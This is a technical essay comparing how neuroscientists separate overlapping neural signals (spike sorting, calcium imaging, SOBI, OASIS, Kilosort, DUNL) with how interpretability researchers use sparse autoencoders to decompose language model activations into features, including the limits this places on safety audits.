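# What neural-recording demixing methods teach about decomposing language model activations

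## Overlapping signals in neural recordings and language models

Demixing means estimating the individual signals that add together in a recording. Neuroscientists need it because their instruments usually pick up several neurons at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, face a problem of the same mathematical form when they try to break a language model's internal state into separate concepts. Neuroscientists have worked on their problem for several decades longer, and they routinely test separation methods on cases where the answer is known. Some interpretability researchers want to base safety decisions on the concepts they separate. How much of the neuroscientists' practice they can borrow depends on how similar the two problems are.

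### Three recordings and one equation

An electrode in brain tissue sits between cells and records small changes in voltage. After filtering, the recording contains the activity of the few neurons nearest the tip, plus background activity from neurons further away, as Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015) explain in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*. Each time a neuron fires, it produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond whose shape at the electrode depends on the cell's branches, distance and orientation. Spike sorting detects these pulses and groups them by shape. Neuroscientists call each group a unit rather than a neuron because it may contain spikes from more than one neuron, as Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*. Current probes have 384 to 1,536 recording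 channels, which helps with sorting because each neuron appears on several channels, but every channel still picks up many neurons.

Calcium imaging films neurons through a microscope. The neurons carry a molecule that glows more brightly when they fire, because firing raises the calcium inside the cell. Where two cells overlap in the image, a pixel records the sum of their brightness. Some microscopes increase this overlap on purpose. Bessel imaging, for example, projects a whole volume of tissue onto one plane, which captures more cells per pixel but requires software to separate them. Pasarkar, Kinsella and colleagues (2023) built *maskNMF* for such footage.

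A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number in that vector rarely has a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that one artificial neuron, meaning one coordinate of the activation, in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore looked for meaning in directions, which are patterns across all the coordinates, and modelled each activation as a weighted sum of them. An activation in the middle of a French contract might be the sum of a direction for French, one for legal language and one for the grammar of the clause.

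The same equation describes all three cases:

xₜ = D zₜ + noise

| Symbol | Electrodes | Calcium imaging | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ | voltages on all channels at one instant | brightness of all pixels in one frame | activation at one layer for one token |
| a column of D | one neuron's spike shape across the channels | one cell's outline in the image | the direction of one feature |
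| an entry of zₜ | that neuron's firing at that instant | that cell's glow in that frame | that feature's strength on that token |
| noise | distant neurons, electronics | background glow, sensor noise | whatever the sum leaves out |

Each entry of zₜ, followed over time, is a source. A spike lasts longer than one sample, so the electrode version of the equation adds columns to D for delayed copies of each source, as in *Revisiting convolutive blind source separation for identifying spiking motor neuron activity* (2025). The equation remains linear with these added columns.

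The addition in this equation is physically true of brain recordings, because voltages and light add up, but for a network it is a hypothesis with partial support. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum approximated the activation for a picture of both, although the pixels did not add in this way. The test covered about ten examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists counterexamples in which a model uses curved or interacting structures, and calls linear representation a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

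### More features than dimensions

From here on, a feature means a direction in activation space that the model itself uses for one concept. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions.

A model with two coordinates can represent three features as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives exactly the right answer. With two features active, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step identifies the right pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. This packing works as long as few features are active together, which is why sparsity matters so much in what follows. Networks have such a filtering step, and *Emergent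 phases of superposition* (2026) describes how it removes the interference between overlapping directions.

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and the typical feature was still about 81 degrees from its closest neighbour.

Whether large language models show superposition is less certain than the phrase "millions of features" suggests. Researchers extracted millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model whose activations have far fewer dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts this as direct evidence. But the experimenter sets the number of directions before training the extraction method, and Barez and colleagues point out that the method can return interpretable directions even without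 superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers indirect evidence from model performance. It uses a toy model to predict that under strong superposition a model's error falls in inverse proportion to its width, and finds that real language models fit this prediction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts that small artificial networks show superposition directly.

### The sparse autoencoder

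The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the standard tool for finding features in language models, has its roots in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called sparse coding to break natural images into sums of a few learned patterns each, and the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Klindt and colleagues trace the method's later use on language. In 2012 a sparse version of word vectors raised precision on a human interpretability test from 46% to 92%, and in 2021 researchers applied sparse coding to the language model BERT. In 2023 they applied a new form of it, the SAE, to the current generation of language models.

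An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latents ẑ, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

ẑ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D̂ẑ + b

W, D̂, b and c are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of D̂, one per latent, form the dictionary. The hats mark estimates: a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature. Training minimises

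loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|ẑᵢ|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number provides no useful gradient for training. An SAE could lower its activity penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening the columns of D̂ to compensate, so implementers fix the columns at length one. Even then, the penalty makes latents weaker than they should be, which newer variants avoid by keeping only the k largest latents on each token.

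Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, each with 512 coordinates. Classical sparse coding searches for the best ẑ separately for each activation, which does not scale to this much data. They also preferred the weaker SAE method because a more powerful search might find features that the model's own simple layers cannot extract.

Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is

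1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x)

and equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Neither number involves the true features. When researchers know those features, because they made the data themselves, they can compare directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the cosine similarity between every latent and every true feature, use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average the similarity over the pairs. The one-to-one rule prevents double credit: if two latents both copy one feature, only one of them can have it. A related measure, recovery, is the share of true features that some latent matches closely.

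### Why many answers fit the same data

Suppose two electrodes record two neurons. A spike in the first neuron adds 2 to channel one and 1 to channel two, and a spike in the second adds 1 to channel one and 2 to channel two. The first neuron fires alone, then the second alone, then both together, so the recordings are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Each row below reproduces these recordings exactly.

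| | Columns of D | z at the three moments | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 4 |
| B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3) | 6 |
| C | (2, 1) and (3, 3) | (1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1) | 4 |

Answer B gives each channel its own neuron. Answer C treats the joint firing as one neuron and lets the other neuron fire a negative amount. Infinitely many other answers fit equally well, because D z = (D M)(M⁻¹z) for every invertible matrix M. A perfect fit therefore cannot identify the sources. The problem lacks identifiability, which holds when the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer.

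Assumptions about the sources narrow the choice. Non-negativity, the assumption that no neuron has a negative firing rate, rules out C. Sparsity, the preference for few non-zero entries, rules out B. Both are needed to leave only A. One can always reorder the sources, or double a column of D and halve its source, but these remaining ambiguities are harmless.

Another common assumption, and the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), is that the sources vary independently. If they do, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to order and scale, a classical result that *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) restates. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that the Gaussian case fails because any rotation of independent, equally scaled Gaussian sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. *Review on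 data analysis methods for mesoscale neural imaging in vivo* (Cai, Wu and Dai, 2022) reports that ICA picks out single cells better than principal component analysis, which assumes less and tends to blend several cells into one component.

Imaging methods also use location, since each cell covers one compact patch of the image. *Multi-scale approaches for high-speed imaging and analysis of large neural populations* combines that constraint with a model of how calcium rises and fades. The calcium model is a temporal prior, an assumption about how a source changes from one moment to the next. The electrode example did not use the order of its three moments, so shuffling them would not change the result. Correlation over time can make the answer unique when the other assumptions fail to.

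No assumption helps distinguish sources that never appear separately in the data. If the two neurons had always fired together, the electrodes would have recorded only (3, 3). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about features that always occur together.

When there are more features than dimensions, z remains ambiguous even when D is known. In the flat example, the first two arrows add up to the opposite of the third, so a coefficient of 1 on each of the first two gives the same activation as a coefficient of −1 on the third. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the usual guarantee that a code with at most m active entries is unique if every set of 2m columns of D is linearly independent. Three arrows in a plane meet this condition only for m = 1. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood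 whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions. Barez and colleagues expect directions in large models to overlap too much to meet them.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that some networks trained to classify allow recovery of the individual variables, either through non-negative, low-energy activations or through sparsity. They also show that if the network has fewer dimensions than the task effectively needs, its best encoding is generally nonlinear, so the mixing equation does not hold.

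### Where neurons and features differ

A neuron exists whether or not anyone records it, so a spike sorter that misses one has made an error, and a second instrument recording the same cell could, at least in principle, settle a dispute about its spikes. A feature is a hypothesis about how a model computes, so two SAEs that give different features could both be serviceable descriptions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are truly composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they found similar features in different models and read this as a sign of some independent existence.

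The two problems also differ in their ratio of measurements to sources. In the footage that Pasarkar and colleagues analysed, a typical cell body covered 100 to 300 pixels, so ordinary least squares can usually estimate the cells' activity once their outlines are known. A language model activation has fewer dimensions than the number of features it supposedly represents, so recovering them is conceivable only if they are sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, in which case every SAE leaves some features out.

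Neighbouring pixels in a neural recording show neighbouring tissue, but the coordinates of a language model activation have no comparable spatial arrangement. One can even rotate the coordinate axes of the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, without changing the relevant computation.

Finally, token order differs from physical time. Calcium from one frame remains in the cell at the next and fades at a rate set by chemistry. No substance carries over between tokens in this way, and the model instead computes each activation from the current token and from information that attention retrieves from earlier positions, which may be one word or several pages back. A temporal prior may still be reasonable because topics and registers persist in text, but it has to be justified by evidence from language and from measurements of the model.

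These differences matter most when someone relies on the result. A safety audit investigates whether a model has a hidden goal, dangerous knowledge or another unwanted property. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a latent that marks deception and finds none active. This is reassuring only if the dictionary has a latent for the model's deception feature, if it has one, and that latent fires whenever the feature does. If the auditor does find an active latent, its label needs supporting evidence. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether removing the latent removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects stay confined to the concept. The finding should also survive retraining from another seed, the random starting point of a training run, and often fewer than half of an SAE's latents do. High explained variance doesn't show that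 any of these conditions hold, since answers B and C reconstructed their recordings perfectly.

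## Separating neural sources by how they change over time

In a real recording, the order of the samples also helps separate the sources, though we did not use it in the electrode example. If the sources change at different speeds, researchers can use correlations between nearby samples to separate them without knowing what any source looks like. If a source responds to each event with a characteristic shape, such as the slow fading of calcium after a spike, they can search the recording for that shape.

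### Differences in autocorrelation

The autocorrelation of a source at lag τ is the correlation between its value now and its value τ samples later. The lag-1 autocorrelation is near 1 for a slowly drifting source and near 0 for an erratic one.

Take two sources with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with each other. The slow source z₁ has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9 and the fast source z₂ has 0.2. Two sensors record them after a rotation by 45 degrees:

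x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The covariance of the channels at the same moment is no help. Each channel has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the covariance between them is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes the identity matrix. A rotation by 10 degrees, or no rotation at all, would give the same matrix. Comparing the channels with themselves one sample later gives something more useful. The diagonal entries are (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 and the others are (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35:

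| | x₁ one sample later | x₂ one sample later |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ now | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| x₂ now | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives 0.9 × (1, 1), and multiplying it by (−1, 1) gives 0.2 × (−1, 1). These two vectors are therefore its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.2, are the autocorrelations of the sources. Projecting the recording onto the eigenvectors, each scaled to length one, undoes the rotation and gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = z₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = z₂.

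If both sources had an autocorrelation of 0.55, the lag-1 matrix would be 0.55 times the identity. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors would not identify the sources. The sources are also hard to separate when their autocorrelations are nearly equal. With values of 0.56 and 0.54, the off-diagonal entries shrink to 0.01, and a small estimation error can obscure them.

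Real mixtures stretch and shear the sources as well as rotating them. AMUSE, the Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction, deals with this by adding a preliminary step. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, trace it to a 1990 proposal by Tong and others. It runs as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from each channel and multiply the recording by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. After this step, called whitening, every direction has variance 1.
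2. Compute the covariance between the whitened recording and a copy of it shifted by one chosen lag.
3. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix and project the whitened recording onto them.

Whitening determines about half of the unknowns in the mixing matrix. For p sources, the mixing matrix has p² unknown entries, and the ordinary covariance matrix supplies p(p + 1)/2 equations. The remaining p(p − 1)/2 unknowns are the angles of a rotation, which the lagged matrix has to determine.

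The order and sign of the recovered sources remain arbitrary. *Indeterminacy and identifiability of blind identification* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 1991) formalizes this by treating answers as equivalent when they differ only in acceptable ways, and defines identifiability in terms of that equivalence.

### Choosing the lags

AMUSE uses a single lag, which can easily be the wrong one. Miettinen and colleagues illustrate their theory with three series, each built by adding fresh noise to fixed multiples of its own past values. The first adds 0.9 times the previous value and 0.09 times the one before that. The second adds −0.99 times the value three steps back, and the third 0.3 times the value two steps back. Their autocorrelations follow from these recipes:

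| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second series | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Third series | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

At lag 1 the second and third series have the same autocorrelation, so AMUSE with that lag can isolate the first series but cannot separate the other two. Lag 2 or lag 3 would separate all three, but someone who has only the mixtures would not have this table to help choose a lag.

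SOBI, or Second-Order Blind Identification, reduces the risk by using several lags together. Belouchrani, Abed-Meraim and colleagues (1997), in *A blind source separation technique using second-order statistics*, introduced it. After whitening, SOBI looks for one rotation that makes all the lagged covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible. If R_τ is the matrix at lag τ and the uᵢ are perpendicular directions of length one, it maximises

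Σ_τ Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ R_τ uᵢ)²

A rotation doesn't change the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so increasing the squared diagonal entries reduces the sum of the squared off-diagonal ones. With unlimited data, a single rotation would diagonalise every matrix exactly. Matrices estimated from a finite recording almost never share their eigenvectors, so SOBI looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of squared off-diagonal entries across all of them.

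The autocovariances of two sources now need to differ at only one of the chosen lags. If they agree at all of them, SOBI cannot distinguish the sources, as *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) notes. No theory determines which lags to include. *A review of second-order blind identification methods* (Pan, Matilainen and colleagues, 2022) reports that many applications use lags 1 to 12 by default and calls this choice arbitrary.

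### When time determines the answer

SOBI also requires sources that are uncorrelated with one another at every lag, so that the present value of one has no linear relation to the later values of another. The mixing and the sources' means, variances and autocovariances must stay constant over the recording, which must have at least as many sensors as sources.

Within these limits SOBI can separate any number of Gaussian sources, which independent component analysis cannot do. Independent component analysis fails because it cannot detect a rotation of Gaussian sources, but that rotation changes the lagged covariances if the sources have different autocorrelations. Ogawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage*, put the two methods in one framework by considering all the transformations of the mixing matrix that leave the measured statistics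 unchanged. After whitening, these include a continuous range of rotations. Either non-Gaussian sources or covariances at several lags can reduce the set to a finite number of harmless reorderings and rescalings. In their simulations, either kind of information suppressed the ambiguity about rotation. An analyst with strong evidence about timing can therefore make weaker assumptions about the distribution of each source.

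Autocorrelation misses some kinds of temporal structure. Suppose a signal arrives in bursts but is equally likely to be positive or negative at each sample. Its autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag, although its size is quite predictable. Variants of SOBI handle such signals by correlating squared values, or other nonlinear functions of the signal, across time.

Pan and colleagues show the difference on a heart recording from a pregnant woman, made with eight sensors, five around the stomach and three on the chest. SOBI with lags 1 to 12 produced one clear heartbeat. A combined method that also used squared values produced two, one about twice as fast as the other, and they attribute the faster one to the fetus. Pan and colleagues knew to look for a second heartbeat, but nothing in SOBI's output indicated that one was missing.

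### More sources than sensors

SOBI does not apply when sources outnumber sensors, as happens with superposition in a language model. The sources' temporal structure can still help, but recovering the mixing matrix and recovering the sources become separate problems.

De Lathauwer and Castaing (2006), in *Second-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, stack the lagged covariance matrices into a three-dimensional array. Each source contributes a fixed pattern to every layer, the product of its mixing column with itself, with a weight proportional to the source's autocovariance at that lag. Although a single matrix can usually be split into such patterns in many ways, the stack can often be split in only one, even when there are more sources than sensors.

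How many sources this allows depends on the number of sensors and lags. For real-valued signals, with at least as many lagged matrices as sources, De Lathauwer and Castaing give these limits for typical mixtures:

| Sensors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sources | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 26 |

Pan and colleagues quote a more conservative limit of 2p − 2 sources for p sensors, or 14 sources for eight sensors. When there are fewer lags than sources, the limit in the 2006 paper is p − 1 + K/2, where K is the number of lags.

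De Lathauwer and Castaing tested the idea on simulated complex-valued signals from four sensors. With five or six sources, 12 lagged matrices and 5,000 samples, they recovered the mixing matrix to about two digits. Recovery was harder with only four lags because the sources' autocovariances were not diverse enough over so short a range.

Even when the mixing matrix is known, the source values remain ambiguous, as they were for the three arrows in a plane. De Lathauwer and Castaing point to further assumptions about the sources, such as sparsity, to resolve the ambiguity. Similarly, temporal statistics could in principle help find the directions of a language model's features, but estimating how active each feature is on a given token would still depend on sparsity.

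A guarantee that needs at least one lag per source would also be hard to meet for a feature set as large as the one in *SynthSAEBench*. It would require 16,384 lagged covariance matrices, estimated from documents longer than 16,384 tokens, and each feature's autocovariance would have to differ enough from the others over that range. Neighbouring lags would probably add little new information for features that follow slowly changing topics. The limits in the table come from simulations and algebra for small sensor arrays, so they provide little evidence about accuracy at this size.

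### Nonlinear mixtures

Everything so far assumes linear mixing. With nonlinear mixing, independence alone no longer determines the sources, and temporal structure becomes more important.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved two such results for nonlinear mixtures. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), they divided a series into segments and trained a network to identify which segment each sample came from. If the sources' variances change enough between segments, a further linear step can unmix the sources from the network's internal representation, though it may recover only a function of each source, such as its square. Their *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017) instead trained a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive samples from pairs matched at random. This method recovers the sources in an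 unknown order, with the scale of each distorted separately. The proof excludes sources whose dependence over time is Gaussian, which SOBI can handle because it assumes linear mixing.

*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that each source usually changes very little from one frame to the next and occasionally jumps. The paper proves that this pattern determines the sources up to order and sign, and reports the same pattern in the movements of objects in natural videos. The assumption is appealing for text, where a topic may persist for a paragraph and then change. But all three results require an invertible mixing function, so that different source values always produce different observations. When a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, this can hold only for restricted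 sets of source values, such as sufficiently sparse ones.

### Calcium that jumps and fades

Autocorrelation methods require only that sources differ in how they change over time. A method that uses a known response shape requires more information, but it can also estimate when the events behind a signal happened.

In calcium imaging the usual starting point is constrained non-negative matrix factorization:

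Y = AC + B + E

This is the mixing equation for all frames at once. Y holds the video, A the cell outlines, C each cell's calcium over time, B the background glow and E the noise. A and C are non-negative, and each outline must stay within a small patch of the image. Microscope lenses implanted deep in the brain produce large background fluctuations. *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video* reports more and cleaner cell signals from a factorization designed to separate these fluctuations first.

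The temporal prior describes one cell's calcium, c, from frame to frame:

cₜ = g cₜ₋₁ + sₜ, with sₜ ≥ 0

Here g is the fraction of calcium that remains after one frame, and sₜ is the amount that new spikes add. With g = 0.9, the calcium from a spike falls by half in six to seven frames. Since sₜ cannot be negative, calcium can jump up at any moment but can never fall faster than this decay rate.

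Rearranging the equation gives the spikes as sₜ = cₜ − g cₜ₋₁, an operation called deconvolution. Suppose g is 0.9 and the calcium in four frames is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 1.729, with none before them. The first frame contains a spike of size 1. The next two contain none, because 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 and 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 are both zero. In the fourth frame, 0.729 is left over from before, so a new spike must have added 1.729 − 0.729 = 1, the same as the first spike even though this frame is the brightest.

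Simple subtraction handles noise badly. Pasarkar and colleagues compare it to differentiation, which amplifies rapid fluctuations. If noise lowers the third reading from 0.81 to 0.76, subtraction gives an impossible spike of −0.05 in that frame and exaggerates the next one. Friedrich, Zhou and Paninski (2017), in *Fast online deconvolution of calcium imaging data*, instead look for the calcium trace that best fits the readings y while obeying the constraint. Their algorithm, OASIS, minimises

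½ Σ(cₜ − yₜ)² + λ Σsₜ

where λ sets a preference for few or small spikes. OASIS moves through the recording from left to right. When a reading falls below the level that natural decay allows, the algorithm pools that frame with the ones before it and fits a single decaying curve to all of them. If the new curve starts too low to be consistent with the frame before it, the pool grows backwards, at most as far as the most recent spike. The result for the noisy example, with λ = 0, is:

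| Frame | Reading | Spike from subtraction | Fitted calcium | Spike from OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.885 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.797 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.729 | 1.045 | 1.729 | 1.012 |

The negative spike is gone, and the final spike is closer to its true size. The algorithm stores only a few numbers for each pool, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Friedrich and colleagues processed about 100,000 traces from a zebrafish brain in real time on a laptop.

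OASIS approximates spike counts, which are whole numbers, by allowing any non-negative value. Analysts also have to estimate g. They commonly do this from the recording's autocovariance, a shortcut that assumes spikes arrive at random at a constant rate. Friedrich and colleagues found that the resulting estimates were often crude and got better ones by fitting g directly.

### Alternating between outlines and activity

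A and C are both unknown, but if either were known, estimating the other would be an ordinary least-squares problem with constraints. The standard algorithm therefore fixes A and improves C, then fixes C and improves A, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

*Multi-scale approaches for high-speed imaging and analysis of large neural populations* left the decay model out of the early rounds of this procedure, required only that C be non-negative, and restored the full temporal constraint near the end. This did not reduce accuracy. The paper also ran the early rounds on a smaller video, in which each frame was the average of 30 original frames and each pixel the average of a 3 × 3 block. Together with a better order of updates, the smaller video cut the time to factorize a patch with 46 neurons from about 35 seconds to one second. In this case, the cells were found mostly through the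 spatial constraints, and the temporal prior refined the result. Language model activations have no spatial layout that could provide similar constraints.

Timing matters more when many cells overlap in the video. Each alternating step can only improve the fit, but the procedure may stop at a poor answer if it starts from one. Mathematical guarantees exist when every cell has at least one pixel or one frame to itself, but dense Bessel images meet neither condition. Pasarkar and colleagues come close to the second condition by deconvolving the video before they look for cells. Two overlapping cells may glow together for many frames, but the spikes that started the glow often occur in different frames. After deconvolution, each cell appears alone in some frames, at least within a small patch, and a neural network trained on simulated images can detect its outline. The factorization of the full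 video then starts from these outlines.

The same idea would apply to features that are active together over long passages but start at different tokens. Their onsets might separate them even when their activation levels do not. The idea would not help with features that always start together.

### Matching and subtracting spike shapes

At a given electrode, a neuron produces nearly the same waveform every time it fires. Kilosort4, a widely used spike sorter, learns these waveforms as templates (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024, *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*). It uses a set of simple, generic templates to find a first batch of spikes, clusters those spikes by shape, and averages each cluster to produce a learned template.

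The next step, matching pursuit, deals with spikes that overlap. It finds the template and time that best explain part of the recording, subtracts that template, and searches what remains. Consider a single channel and two neurons, one with the waveform (−4, 2) and the other with (−1, −2). The first fires at sample 1 and the second at sample 2, so the channel records:

(−4, 2, 0) + (0, −1, −2) = (−4, 1, −2)

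Neither waveform is easy to see in the middle of this signal. Subtracting the first template at sample 1 reduces the squared error from 21 to 5, more than any other single subtraction would. The remainder is (0, −1, −2), which is exactly the second template. Subtracting the second template there now removes the remaining error of 5, whereas it would have removed only 1 before the first subtraction. Pachitariu and colleagues say that Kilosort is the only major spike-sorting platform that performs this subtraction.

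Kilosort4 then discards its templates and clusters the cleaned-up spikes again to decide which neuron each belongs to. After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for a short interval called the refractory period. Two separate neurons would occasionally fire within that interval of each other by chance. If the spikes in two clusters never do, they probably come from one neuron, and the algorithm merges the clusters.

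Kilosort4 did better than its competitors in its developers' simulations. Its central assumption is that a neuron's waveform stays the same. Slow electrode movement can violate this, so the software corrects for that movement first.

### Spikes recorded through muscle

Template matching becomes difficult when many sources are active at once, as in recordings from electrodes on the skin above a contracting muscle. Each motor neuron drives tens to hundreds of muscle fibres, and each spike produces an electrical response that lasts for many samples, so responses from different neurons overlap heavily during strong contractions.

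*Revisiting convolutive blind source separation for identifying spiking motor neuron activity* explains the usual alternative. The analyst adds delayed copies of each channel to the recording, to match the delayed copies of each source in the mixing equation. After whitening, the algorithm searches for a projection whose output is as non-Gaussian as possible. A single spike train is far from Gaussian because it is zero most of the time, but a sum of many spike trains is closer to Gaussian. The most non-Gaussian projection is therefore likely to contain the spikes of one neuron.

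Delays provide limited new information because each delayed channel also adds delayed copies of the sources as unknowns. With R added delays, M channels give M(R + 1) measurements of N(L + R) unknowns, where N is the number of neurons and L is the length of a response in samples. If there are more neurons than channels, the unknowns outnumber the measurements no matter how many delays are added.

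The method is a form of independent component analysis, so it also assumes that the sources are independent, which is not strictly true. A spike train is not independent of its own delayed copies, and motor neurons that share inputs tend to fire together. The method still works when the spike trains are sparse enough. In simulations, detection was biased towards neurons with large responses when the spike trains were more correlated or the responses more similar.

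For each neuron the same study defines a separability score:

separability = 1 − (largest spike from any other source) / (spike from the neuron itself)

Both sizes are measured in the output of the best projection. If the neuron's own spikes have height 1 and the strongest interfering signal has height 0.4, the score is 0.6. This method cannot recover a neuron with a score of zero or less. Even an analyst who knew every response perfectly usually could not recover all the neurons, and analysts normally treat the weaker ones as noise. An analogous score for features would be easy to calculate on artificial data, where the true directions are known.

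Some of the method's traditional rules have turned out to be too strict. Under one guideline, a response had to be shorter than the interval between spikes. But researchers have identified spikes in ultrasound recordings, where a muscle's mechanical twitch lasts at least two to three times longer than that interval.

### Sparse deconvolution as a neural network

The methods above separate neurons from one another, while DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning) separates a single neuron's responses to different events. This is closer to the interpretability problem, where one coordinate of an activation may respond to several unrelated concepts. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of dopamine neurons, which respond both to a stimulus's value and to how much it stands out.

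DUNL models a neuron's average activity as a sum of kernels, each placed at the times of certain events and scaled by the strength of the response. A kernel is a response shape, such as calcium's decaying curve. DUNL learns its kernels from data. The times and strengths form a sparse code, which is mostly zeros.

To estimate that code, DUNL turns an optimisation procedure into a network. In the simplest version, for ordinary Gaussian noise, each step is

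ẑ ← ReLU(ẑ + αKᵀ(x − Kẑ) − αλ)

K is the matrix that places kernels at every possible time, α is the step size, and λ sets the penalty on activity. Each step computes what the current estimate doesn't explain, uses it to adjust the code, and sets negative entries to zero. Unrolling turns a fixed number of these steps into successive layers of a network whose weights are the kernels. One can train this network like any other and still read its weights as response shapes.

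The encoder of a standard SAE resembles only the first step. Starting from ẑ = 0, the formula reduces to ReLU(αKᵀx − αλ), a linear map followed by ReLU. Later steps let one active entry explain away the evidence for another, which a single step cannot do. The standard SAE also treats every token separately, unlike DUNL and the temporal SAEs built by some interpretability researchers.

*Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* applies DUNL to recordings of olfactory cortex neurons in mice smelling irregular pulses of odour. It models spike counts with a Poisson distribution, learns one kernel per neuron, and unrolls the encoder for 100 steps. It also gives DUNL the pulse times, so DUNL has to estimate only the shape and strength of each response. This problem has far fewer possible answers than one in which the event times are unknown too.

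Ba points out that people still have to label the components that DUNL or an SAE extracts, and asks whether those components are the true ones. Unrolling makes a model's assumptions visible in its structure, but doesn't show that they are correct.

### What the methods would require of a feature

Each method's assumptions are reasonable for the signal it was designed for. The table covers whether they also hold for features in a language model. Where a question is marked empirical, the model's design does not settle it, so it has to be answered by measurement.

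| Method | Assumption about the source | Does a language model feature meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AMUSE and SOBI | Uncorrelated with other sources at all lags | Doubtful, since some concepts regularly follow others |
| | Distinct autocorrelation, stable over time | Empirical |
| | No more sources than measurements | No, if the superposition hypothesis is right |
| Separation with more sources than sensors | Sufficiently different autocovariances over many lags | Empirical, and demanding for thousands of features |
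| Nonlinear methods | Changing variance, non-Gaussian dependence, or small changes with rare jumps | Empirical |
| | Invertible mixing | Not in general under superposition |
| Calcium factorization | Non-negative | SAEs impose this, which does not show that it is true |
| | Sudden rise, then decay at a fixed rate | Nothing in the model enforces it |
| Template matching | The same waveform at every event | A fixed direction is the linear hypothesis, but a fixed course over tokens is a further assumption |
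| | Refractory period | No known counterpart |
| Muscle separation | Sparse, nearly independent events with a repeatable response | Sparsity is a working assumption, and the rest is empirical |
| DUNL | Sparse events, each followed by a learned kernel | Empirical, though the kernel can take many shapes |

Violating the first assumption can cause noticeable errors. If the earlier sources with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2 also influence each other, with a lag-1 covariance of 0.2 between them when averaged over both directions, the eigenvectors of the lagged matrix will be about 15 degrees off from the true source directions. Such dependencies are common in text. For example, questions precede answers, and an opening bracket makes a closing one likely.

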